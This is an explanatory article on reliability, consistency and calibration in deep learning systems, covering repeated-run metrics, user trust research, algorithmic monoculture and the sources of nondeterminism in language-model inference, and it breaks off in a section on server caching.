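# Reliability and Consistent Outputs in Deep Learning Systems, and Their Role in Trust and Developer Accountability

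## What do reliability and consistency mean for a neural network?

In deep learning, engineers build software by training a neural network on examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The reliability of a deep learning system is how dependably it gives correct results under the conditions in which people use it. Consistency is the narrower property of giving the same result whenever the input, or its meaning, is the same. People often confuse these two properties with each other and with accuracy, which is the share of test inputs a system gets right, but a network can do very well on one of the three and badly on another.

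### How a classifier works and how people grade it

The simplest case is an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to a category. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a *Nature* review of deep learning, describe how to build one that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. The builders collect a large set of images and label each one. They feed an image into the network, which turns the pixel values into a list of scores, one for each category. Before training, the scores are useless. A formula measures the error, which is how far the scores are from the desired ones. The training procedure then calculates whether a tiny increase in each of the network's adjustable values, called weights, would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over many small batches of images until the average error stops falling.

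The result is a function from images to scores, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer. LeCun and colleagues show a network that, given a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog, scores "Samoyed" at 16, "Papillon" at 5.7, "Pomeranian" at 2.7 and "white wolf" at 0.4. The task is hard because two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places can differ greatly pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds can be nearly alike. The network has to ignore differences in pose and background, even when they are large, and respond to the small differences that distinguish a Samoyed from a wolf.

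A network could score well on its training images just by fitting their peculiarities, so its builders grade it on a held-out test set of labelled images that they didn't use in training. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split "one simple trick": researchers can do whatever they like with the training set, but they rank the models on the test set. The labels they grade against are called the ground truth.

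A language model extends the scheme to text. It scores every possible next word or piece of a word, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a booking database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that an agent works over many turns and changes its surroundings as it goes, so an early mistake can spread into later steps.

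### Five properties that come apart

A neural network can be accurate on a test set but unreliable in the conditions where people use it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of reliability from an international standard: a reliable item can do what its users require "without failure", for a stated period and under stated conditions. An accuracy figure alone does not describe those conditions. A classifier that gets 99% of sharp daylight photographs right may be unreliable in an app that people mostly open at night. For this reason, NIST wants every accuracy figure to come with a description of a realistic test set that represents the expected use.

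Robustness is the property that researchers on image classifiers have studied most. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the usual definition, in which a classifier is robust around an image if it gives the same label to all images that differ from that one by no more than some small amount in any pixel. A looser version gives the probability that an image drawn at random from this set receives a particular label.

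Neither version requires the label to be correct. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input. Changing the pixels never changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust but useless. They therefore count only robustness to the ground truth, which they call astuteness and define as the probability that an image from the region receives its *correct* label. This stricter sense is more useful, so robustness should mean keeping the correct result when the input or its surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Engineers can also calculate a failure rate from astuteness if they weight each region by its probability in actual use (the operational profile).

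The dog classifier does well on other measures too. Suppose a tenth of the test pictures show dogs. Its accuracy is then 10%, but its consistency is perfect, since the same picture always gets the same answer. It can even have perfect calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual measure of calibration to agents. It is calculated by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. If the dog classifier gives every answer a confidence of 10%, all its answers fall into one bin, 10% of them are right, and the gap is zero.

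A system can be consistent, calibrated and (in the looser sense) robust while being wrong nine times out of ten. A very accurate classifier can still state 99% confidence in every answer, including its mistakes, or switch from a right answer to a wrong one when someone slightly blurs the image. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, so builders can't assume that work on one will improve the other.

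### Right once and right every time

To separate accuracy from consistency, testers have to run the same input more than once, and there are two common ways to score the runs. The earlier one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It comes from tests of code generation, where a programmer can let the model try several times and keep whichever program passes the checks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) added pass^k (spoken "pass hat k"), the probability that *all* k attempts are correct, in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers' shop orders and flight bookings. They had customer service in mind, where many people may bring an agent essentially the same request, and a success on another run doesn't help a customer whose request failed.

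If p is the probability of success on a given input, and the attempts are independent, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k are equal. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, its chance of succeeding every time is about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once is about 98%.

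Two imaginary classifiers show what the pair of numbers adds to accuracy. Classifier A always fails on the same 5% of inputs and always succeeds on the rest. Classifier B fails at random 5% of the time on every input.

| | Accuracy | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Classifier B | 95% | about 81% | over 99.99% |

A gives the same result every time it receives the same input, so 95% of inputs succeed on all four attempts and 5% fail on all four. For any input, B's chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.95^4, or about 0.81, and its chance of failing four times in a row is 0.05^4, or about six in a million.

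A's failures are easier to predict. Once somebody has found what the 5% of inputs it gets wrong have in common, the people running A can send those inputs to a human or collect more training examples like them. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that a fixed, identifiable set of failures in an agent allows targeted debugging and safe deployment with guardrails, while scattered failures do not. Until somebody identifies that set, A is arguably the more dangerous of the two, because a user who doubts a wrong answer and runs A again will get the same one back.

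Retrying can fix B's failures but not A's. The figure of over 99.99% holds only if someone can recognise the correct attempt among the four. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that, but a radiologist's assistant with four conflicting readings of one scan can't. Without such a check, taking the majority answer of three attempts would still raise B's accuracy from 95% to about 99.3%, as long as its errors are independent, but it wouldn't improve A's accuracy.

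Average accuracy alone is not enough to calculate pass^4. Raising A's 95% accuracy to the fourth power gives 81%, which is 14 points below its true pass^4 of 95%. Most real systems presumably lie between A and B, handling some inputs reliably and others less so. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that testers must compute both metrics for each task separately and then average them. One of their examples is an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the remaining quarter. Its average success rate is 35%. Squaring that average gives a pass^2 of 12%, but working task by task gives 19%.

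In practice, testers don't know p and have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for instance, collects six answers to each question and computes pass^4 from them. If five of the six answers are correct, 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers include only correct ones, so the estimate is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead gives 48%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average.

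More runs don't make up for too few tasks, either. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found an average success rate of 48%. Treating all 400 outcomes as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for performance on tasks of that kind was 7.3 points, because the 400 runs covered only 20 tasks.

Much published testing falls well short of this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that many papers report only pass@1, the single-attempt success rate, often from one run of the benchmark. One run cannot distinguish A from B.

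### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Repeated runs under identical conditions capture only part of what people want from a reliable system. To measure the rest, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how older industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing handle reliability. They found four concerns that recur under different names, and devised scores for each to evaluate AI agents.

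Consistency, in their scheme, means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, because good average performance doesn't help a pilot who can't predict what the software will do on the next run. An agent is inconsistent if it gets the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and denies it twice. Their score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. If approval was the right decision, the refund agent scores 0.04. By the same formula, classifier A scores 1 and classifier B scores 0.81. A system that failed every time would also score 1, so the score used alone would reward consistent failure.

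Robustness is the ability to keep working well when conditions depart from the normal. Aviation authorities, for example, have sensors tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. For an agent, the change can be much more ordinary. If an airline updates its flight database so that it returns the same details in a different order, the agent may read off the wrong departure time. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones, and they cap the result at 1. They also count rewordings as changed conditions, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". A rewording tests consistency too, because the meaning is the same. An agent that gets both versions wrong in the same way is consistent but not robust.

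Predictability concerns whether people can tell in advance when a system is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each. With an agent, the warning would normally come from its stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that lets a code-reviewing agent block changes automatically whenever its confidence exceeds 85%. The team then discovers that the agent's 90%-confidence warnings are right only 55% of the time, and that it has blocked dozens of sound changes. Calibration would fix that policy, but it isn't sufficient in general. An agent that states 70% confidence for every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users choose which answers to check.

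In this scheme, safety means only how much harm failures do. Aviation certification aims to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, and tolerates minor faults far more often. Two file-management agents might each complete 80% of their tasks; one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other occasionally deletes documents permanently. They are equally accurate, but the second is less safe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide a rare disaster among many good results.

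Reliability still needs to be distinguished from accuracy as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate system would also be consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In their tests, reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. Two models can in principle behave very differently even when both are 95% accurate, as classifiers A and B show.

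Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton describe the four dimensions as a "working operationalization", a set of things that researchers can measure today, and say they are not redefining reliability. Engineers classically define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. To apply this definition, they need to know what counts as a failure, how often each kind of demand will arise, and what the operating conditions are. They can at least try to supply these for an image classifier, because a failure is a wrong label and they can estimate which images will come in. The Princeton group argues that all three are still ill-defined for agents. For example, nobody has settled whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right outcome by an unsafe route. The group acknowledges that other researchers could reasonably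 choose different metrics, and points out that software reliability engineering began in much the same way, with people counting defects and estimating failure rates before formal models existed.

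## Why do people need consistent results, and when is trust in them justified?

Classifiers A and B from the previous section are equally accurate, but A always fails on the same 5% of inputs and B fails at random. How much that difference matters depends on who has to deal with the failures. They may be users who read a system's answers, operators who build procedures around it, people it makes decisions about, or auditors who check it from outside.

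### What inconsistency costs

A user has to decide whether to rely on each answer or check it. A lawyer who has learned that a chatbot summarises contracts well but invents case citations can check the citations and rely on the summaries. If errors can turn up anywhere, the lawyer has to either check everything, which may take as long as doing the work unaided, or accept some errors. One American interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026) called this need to check a permanent "fact-check tax".

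In that study, a version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries over one week in December 2025, and software built on Claude sorted their answers. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). In a separate count, 37% of interviewees mentioned unreliability getting in the way of good decisions, while 22% mentioned AI improving their decisions. About four in five of the 37% had seen the problem themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers interviewed had seen it, although lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits to their decisions.

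Besides inconsistency, these figures include invented facts, fake citations and the time people spend checking. Interviewees could raise several concerns, and for many of them unreliability was not the main one. They were also all active users of Claude, who encounter its errors directly. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans at about the same time, the most common fear was job loss (64%), followed by cognitive dependency (56%).

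Operators write procedures around the pattern of a system's errors, so a change in that pattern can do harm even when accuracy rises. Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to predict which patients will soon need readmission. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have unusual histories. The classifier is right about half of those and all of the other 800, so its accuracy is 90%. The doctors have learned this, so they accept its predictions for the 800 and judge the 200 themselves. They get 180 of those right, which brings the combined accuracy to 98%.

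An update then raises the classifier's accuracy to 94%. It now gets 180 of the 200 unusual patients right, but only 760 of the 800 ordinary ones. If the doctors keep to their habits, the joint accuracy falls from 98% to 94%, and their work on the unusual patients no longer improves it. The numbers are invented, but an update can lower joint accuracy in this way whenever people have learned where the old version fails and the new version fails somewhere else.

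The people a system judges usually see one output and cannot run it again. The refund agent in the previous section approved the same request in three of five runs. Two customers with identical claims could get opposite decisions, and neither would have reason to suspect that another run might have produced a different one.

Auditors need to be able to repeat a result. If an auditor reports a wrong answer and the developer then gets a right one to the same question, a single rerun can't show whether somebody fixed the fault or it just didn't recur. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact complained in August 2026 that there was no independent, public-interest mechanism for systematically checking whether chatbots are accurate and consistent, and then started one. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten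 weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. One of their five criteria was whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of a question.

Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The more common faults were out-of-date information and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. Clear inconsistencies appeared only "in a handful of cases", including one where a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. The test had only 22 questions, so it doesn't show how often chatbots in general fail. But a checker who asked each question on only one day would have missed these inconsistencies.

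### Steady models, unsteady advice

A system can answer a repeated question consistently and still give one person very different advice on different days. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) showed this with financial advice in *Same Person, Different Advice*. Advisers commonly ask how much risk a client is willing to take, and language models rely heavily on the reply when recommending what share of the client's savings to put into stocks. But people don't answer this question very consistently. In a US panel survey, 3,712 people chose one of four statements about risk in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% chose a different statement the second time.

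Bakshi and colleagues described each of 800 households from this panel to seven language models from five companies. Every profile gave the household's 2007 age, education, income and wealth, plus one answer to the risk question. They ran each profile once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and changed nothing else. For the first 200 households, they also submitted identical prompts twice to measure how much the advice varied when the prompt stayed the same. The table gives the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

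| Model | Same prompt twice | Risk answer from 2007, then 2009: all households | Only households whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.5 | 15.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 34.3 |

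By the definition in the previous section, these models were very consistent, since their advice varied by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the input stayed the same. Replacing each household's first risk answer with its second moved the advice by 10 to 16 points on average, even though most households gave the same answer both times. Rewording the prompt or lowering the models' randomness setting made little difference to these swings. The instability came from changes in the clients' answers, which the models' advice closely followed.

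Some change in the advice is right, because a client who has really become more cautious should get more cautious advice. The two interviews also fell on either side of the 2008 financial crisis, which must have changed some people's minds. To avoid the effect of the crisis, Bakshi and colleagues used a European study in which 171 people had twice rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, six months apart. The swings were just as large, at 11 to 18 points.

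How far *should* the advice move? Bakshi and colleagues answer with classical test theory, a branch of statistics that treats an answer as a person's true attitude plus random noise. Let ρ be the reliability of the answer, meaning the share of its variation that reflects true attitudes, and let R² be the share of its variation that the other facts in the profile already predict. When an answer differs from what the facts predict, the best estimate of the person's attitude moves by only a fraction λ of the difference:

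λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

In the US panel ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, so λ is about 0.33. A household that answers one level above what its facts predict should count as about a third of a level above.

To test whether the models were already allowing for unreliable answers, Bakshi and colleagues added a line telling them that answers to this question were very reliable. Five of the seven models responded almost exactly as strongly as they had without the line, and the two Claude models responded somewhat more strongly. If the responses with the line show how each model would advise a client whose true attitude it knew, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as the measured reliability justified. That assumption is hard to check, and the ratio is smaller if the answer is more reliable than the panel suggests. With ρ at 0.8, it falls to between 1.3 and 1.5 for six models and to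 almost 1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The swings in the table do not depend on the assumption or on the value of ρ.

The instability was also greater for younger households, with an average swing of 20.4 points for those under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' recommendations shifted more in response, because the models cap the stock share they recommend to older clients. Poorer households also had larger swings, but most of that difference disappeared once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for age, income and education.

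Telling the models that the client's answer about risk was noisy reduced the swings in their advice, but it also pulled the recommendations towards a generic middle. Clients who had refused all financial risk were advised to hold 22% stocks instead of 4%. That may correct the mistake of a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides a clear instruction from one who meant it.

Asking a follow-up question worked much better. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client's new answer was one level away from the previous one. When the adviser gave advice immediately, it moved by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser first asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the advice moved by only 1.9 points. When the client said the change was deliberate, the advice moved slightly more than it would have without the question. Real clients may reply less clearly than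 the scripted ones, who always knew whether they had made a mistake.

Bakshi and colleagues do not claim to know the right stock share for anyone, or that human advisers do better. Their result still matters for trust, because a client who asks twice and gets the same recommendation would find it reassuring but would have learned only that the model repeats itself. A company that tests its AI adviser on a fixed set of imaginary clients would miss the problem for the same reason.

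### How people come to trust a system

People seldom have an audit to help them decide whether to trust a model. They have their own experience of it and sometimes an accuracy figure from the developer. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how laypeople combine the two. Their large randomised experiments varied both a model's stated accuracy on held-out data and the accuracy participants observed in practice. They measured trust by asking participants how much they trusted the model and by counting how often participants revised their own predictions to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could change depending on the observed accuracy.

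Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied the effects of a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy, and the confidence it attaches to each prediction. Confidence influenced how accurate people believed the model to be. But stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether people followed its predictions, especially once they had seen the model at work.

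Personal experience with a system is usually a small sample, even though it seems reasonable to trust it over a developer's figure. A system that is right 90% of the time will give ten right answers in a row about 35% of the time, so some new users will see a perfect record while others will see an error on the first day.

An early error can damage a system's reputation. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants had to choose whether to tie their incentives to the future predictions of an algorithm or a human. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

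The participants were choosing between two forecasters by their overall results, and they turned down the one they had seen do better. A partial defense of their choice is that an algorithm that makes a mistake may well repeat it on every similar input, as classifier A does, while a person may notice and learn.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. It also points out that other researchers have cited the 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues as if it measured how often people use algorithms in general. The 2015 paper covers what happens after people see an algorithm fail. The two results are compatible if people start with high expectations and react strongly to the first visible error, though neither paper by itself establishes that sequence. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a later set of experiments by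 Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

Better information does not necessarily solve the problem either. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy figure. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but people who understood it better did not necessarily rely on the system more sensibly or get better results with it. This is perhaps unsurprising, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

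### When trust is justified

People can trust a system more or less than they should. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated equipment, argues that designers should aim for trust that matches what the equipment can do. People who trust it too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little miss out on useful help.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) adds the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In principle, one can test this by making the system worse and seeing whether trust falls. If people trust a medical classifier because its interface looks professional, they would trust it just as much if it were wrong twice as often, so their trust is unwarranted even if the classifier is excellent.

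Consistency alone is poor grounds for trust. Suppose people run a system twice on questions that each have one right answer. Wherever the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so if the runs disagree on a share *d* of the questions, at least *d*/2 of all the answers are wrong. Two runs of classifier B would disagree on at least 9.5% of inputs, so at least 4.75% of its answers must be wrong, which is close to its true error rate of 5%. Two runs of classifier A would never disagree, although it is wrong just as often. Agreement therefore gives almost no information about how many errors there are, even though disagreement proves that some exist. A researcher in Anthropic's interviews described getting answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong in subtle but compounding ways".

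Nobody can follow a neural network's workings in detail, so people often suggest justifying trust in it through transparency, which means showing how the network reached its output. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, the philosopher Durán argues that transparency is not necessary, because people are justified in believing the output of a reliable method and can recognise such a method by signs outside the algorithm. The signs he lists include sound technical work on the data and code, a connection to established scientific theory and practice, and acceptance by scientists and others after open debate. None of these guarantees reliability, and how much each one counts depends on the use.

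Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish the faces of convicted or wanted people from everyone else's. It scored 0.954 on AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, which is not quite what AUC means, but his argument doesn't depend on the difference. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on photographs with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result did not come merely from memorising the photographs.

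Although the technical work was competent and the score was high, Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal, because facial traits alone can't support that conclusion. Transparency would not help them, because knowing which facial measurements led to the label "criminal" explains how the network produced the label but gives no reason to think it is true. Examining the surrounding science does reveal the problem.

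Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that a good record is not enough and explains why it can mislead even when the task makes sense. Training can produce many different networks that score equally well on the same test set but behave very differently in use. In many real settings, rare events are also more common than they would be under a bell curve, so even a large test set will miss many of them. And because nobody can interpret the network's workings, scientists can rarely say under which conditions it will fail.

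Duede argues that trusting a trained network isn't comparable to trusting a thermometer or an expert, which people also trust without being able to inspect them. A thermometer relies on a regular physical process, and a simulation carries out a procedure that comes from theory. Scientists have neither assurance with a trained network, and they don't stand in the same relation to its processing as to an expert's reasoning. Duede thinks trust in networks can be justified, but that philosophers still have to work out what justifies it.

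Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, asks for more than Durán does. Any estimate of how often a model will be wrong rests on assumptions that data alone can never settle, because infinitely many models fit the same data and give different predictions about the next case. This is true of ordinary science too. Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before they found conditions where the laws fail. But a traditional scientific model has relatively few assumptions, which people can examine. A deep network has a vast number of adjustable values, and Scorzato argues that this complexity makes its reliability much harder to assess. He concludes that people can't plausibly estimate a model's reliability from statistics alone and must first be able to interpret the model.

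All three hold that a high test score is not enough. They disagree about what else is needed to trust a network on inputs that nobody has tested yet. Durán's approach will expose a network that keeps failing, but only after the failures have accumulated. A sign outside the algorithm can also give a warning in advance, however, as it does with the criminal faces. Scorzato wants grounds for confidence beforehand, but few large networks could meet that demand today, and people would have to give up some systems that appear to work well.

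Duede and Scorzato both make an exception for cases where someone checks the results independently, which makes the dispute matter less. If a network suggests promising drug molecules and a laboratory tests every one, those tests justify the final belief, and a poor network only wastes time. Scorzato notes that such checks don't help where people need to know how many cases a system has missed. A hospital that takes a biopsy whenever a classifier flags a scan will discover the classifier's false alarms, but not the tumours it failed to flag.

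### The case against consistency

Consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for ten story ideas or ten poster designs doesn't want the same one ten times. Variation also helps wherever someone can pick out the good attempts. These cases are a weaker objection to consistency than they seem, because they have no single right answer to repeat. The person asking for posters may still want every one to be the right size and spell the client's name correctly.

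A more serious objection is that when many organizations use the same consistent model to make decisions about people, its errors can fall on the same people every time. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that a qualified applicant is rejected by all ten is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same perfectly consistent model and give it the same information, the chance is one in ten, so 100 out of 1,000 qualified applicants get no offer from any of them. Each employer's accuracy is the same in both cases, and so is the average number of wrong rejections per qualified applicant, which is one.

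Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary decisions become a special moral concern when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out of a whole range of opportunities. They think an arbitrary decision by one employer usually isn't, since the applicant can try elsewhere. They suggest adding some randomness to the decisions, which means giving up consistency on purpose.

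Employers may also lose out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses a mathematical model of firms that compete for the same candidates and rank them with either a shared algorithm or their own independent evaluations. It shows that the firms can hire worse candidates overall when they all use the algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each firm separately. When firms evaluate candidates independently, one may spot a good candidate whom another has underrated, but a shared ranking repeats the same mistake at every firm.

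One reply is that the problem arises because many employers use the same model, so different employers could use different models instead. Each model could still be consistent, and an applicant whom one model misjudges would have a fair chance with the next. This only works if the models make different mistakes, which is doubtful when their developers train them on much the same data.

Another reply is that randomness has drawbacks for the applicants it is supposed to protect. If one employer's software accepts a candidate on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday, the rejected candidate has a reasonable complaint, and an auditor will find it harder to establish what went wrong. A consistent error can at least be found, and correcting it helps everyone it affected. An openly announced lottery among borderline candidates would avoid some of these problems, because the employer would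 choose where chance enters and could explain it to the candidates. That is not possible when the variation is an accident of how the software runs.

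## Why do outputs vary between runs, wordings and versions?

A network's weights stop changing once training ends, so the same input should produce the same output every time. Image classifiers come close to this, but language models often don't, partly because their operators deliberately add randomness and partly because computers don't always do the arithmetic in the same order. Outputs also change when somebody rewords the input, retrains the network from scratch or replaces it with a newer version.

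### Randomness by design

To choose each token (a word or a piece of a word), the software behind a language model turns the model's scores into probabilities and usually makes a random draw, a step known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw falls on a token with a lower score. If sᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

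If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1. That chance falls to 62% at a temperature of 2 and rises to 88% at 0.5. It approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, so engineers use "temperature 0" to mean that the software always takes the token with the highest score. An image classifier, by default, also picks the label with the highest score.

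Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a different draw early on can lead to an entirely different answer. A computer generates these draws from a starting number called a seed, and reusing the seed repeats the draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, in which users can attach a seed to each request. The same prompt and seed then give the same text, even at a high temperature. This works only because the mode also prevents the changes in scores that ordinarily occur between runs.

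### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. How much the rounding loses depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), written by Horace He, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

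- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The format in this example keeps only about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to such a large number changes nothing, and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

A network's scores come from sums with thousands of terms, and adding those terms in a different order can change the scores slightly. One common explanation is that the order depends on which of the many cores in a GPU, the type of chip that runs most networks, finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) partly attributes the variation to this. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab argues that this can't be the main reason, because the calculations that produce a language model's answers almost never add numbers in the order that cores finish. When he multiplied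 the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) likewise reports identical results for identical inputs, as long as the chip model, the software, the number format and the division of the model between chips stay the same.

A server processes requests in groups called batches, and the size of the batch changes between runs. When the batch is large, each core can work out a whole sum for one request. When it is small, the software splits each sum between several cores, which would otherwise be idle, and then adds their partial results. A sum of 100 numbers might become five sums of 20. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round differently. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between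 their requests.

The resulting differences are tiny and usually have no effect unless two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which two runs of the same prompt produced identical tokens before diverging. In the first run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the second, it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". By the formula above, the first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of about 0.125 between the scores. The 16-bit format in use can only represent numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so if the scores lay in that range, they were a single rounding step apart in the first run.

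An image classifier seldom has this problem, because only images on the border between two categories are at risk. In the earlier Samoyed example, the right category scored 16 and the runner-up 5.7, a gap too large for this kind of rounding error to close. A language model may make thousands of choices in one answer, and if two options are nearly tied at any of them, a rounding error can change that choice and all the text that follows.

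He measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so completions can differ in wording without disagreeing about Feynman's life.

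The effect of this is clearer on problems with a single right answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. That model writes out long chains of reasoning, which gives a small difference many chances to grow. The accuracy of two models that answer more briefly varied by less than 2 points.

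The 9-point figure probably overstates the usual effect, since the AIME set has only 30 problems and each one is worth over 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's score varied by about 1 point. But researchers report AIME scores from single runs, and a difference of a few points between two models could easily come from the machines used. When Yuan and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, which require much less rounding, the variation on the AIME problems disappeared.

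### Caches, compressed weights and different chips

Servers also save time by caching. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, but many prompts begin with text the server has just processed. An agent, for example, resends the entire conversation at every step. The server therefore reuses its saved intermediate results for that text and computes only the rest. This changes how many tokens it processes at once, which can again change the order of the sums.

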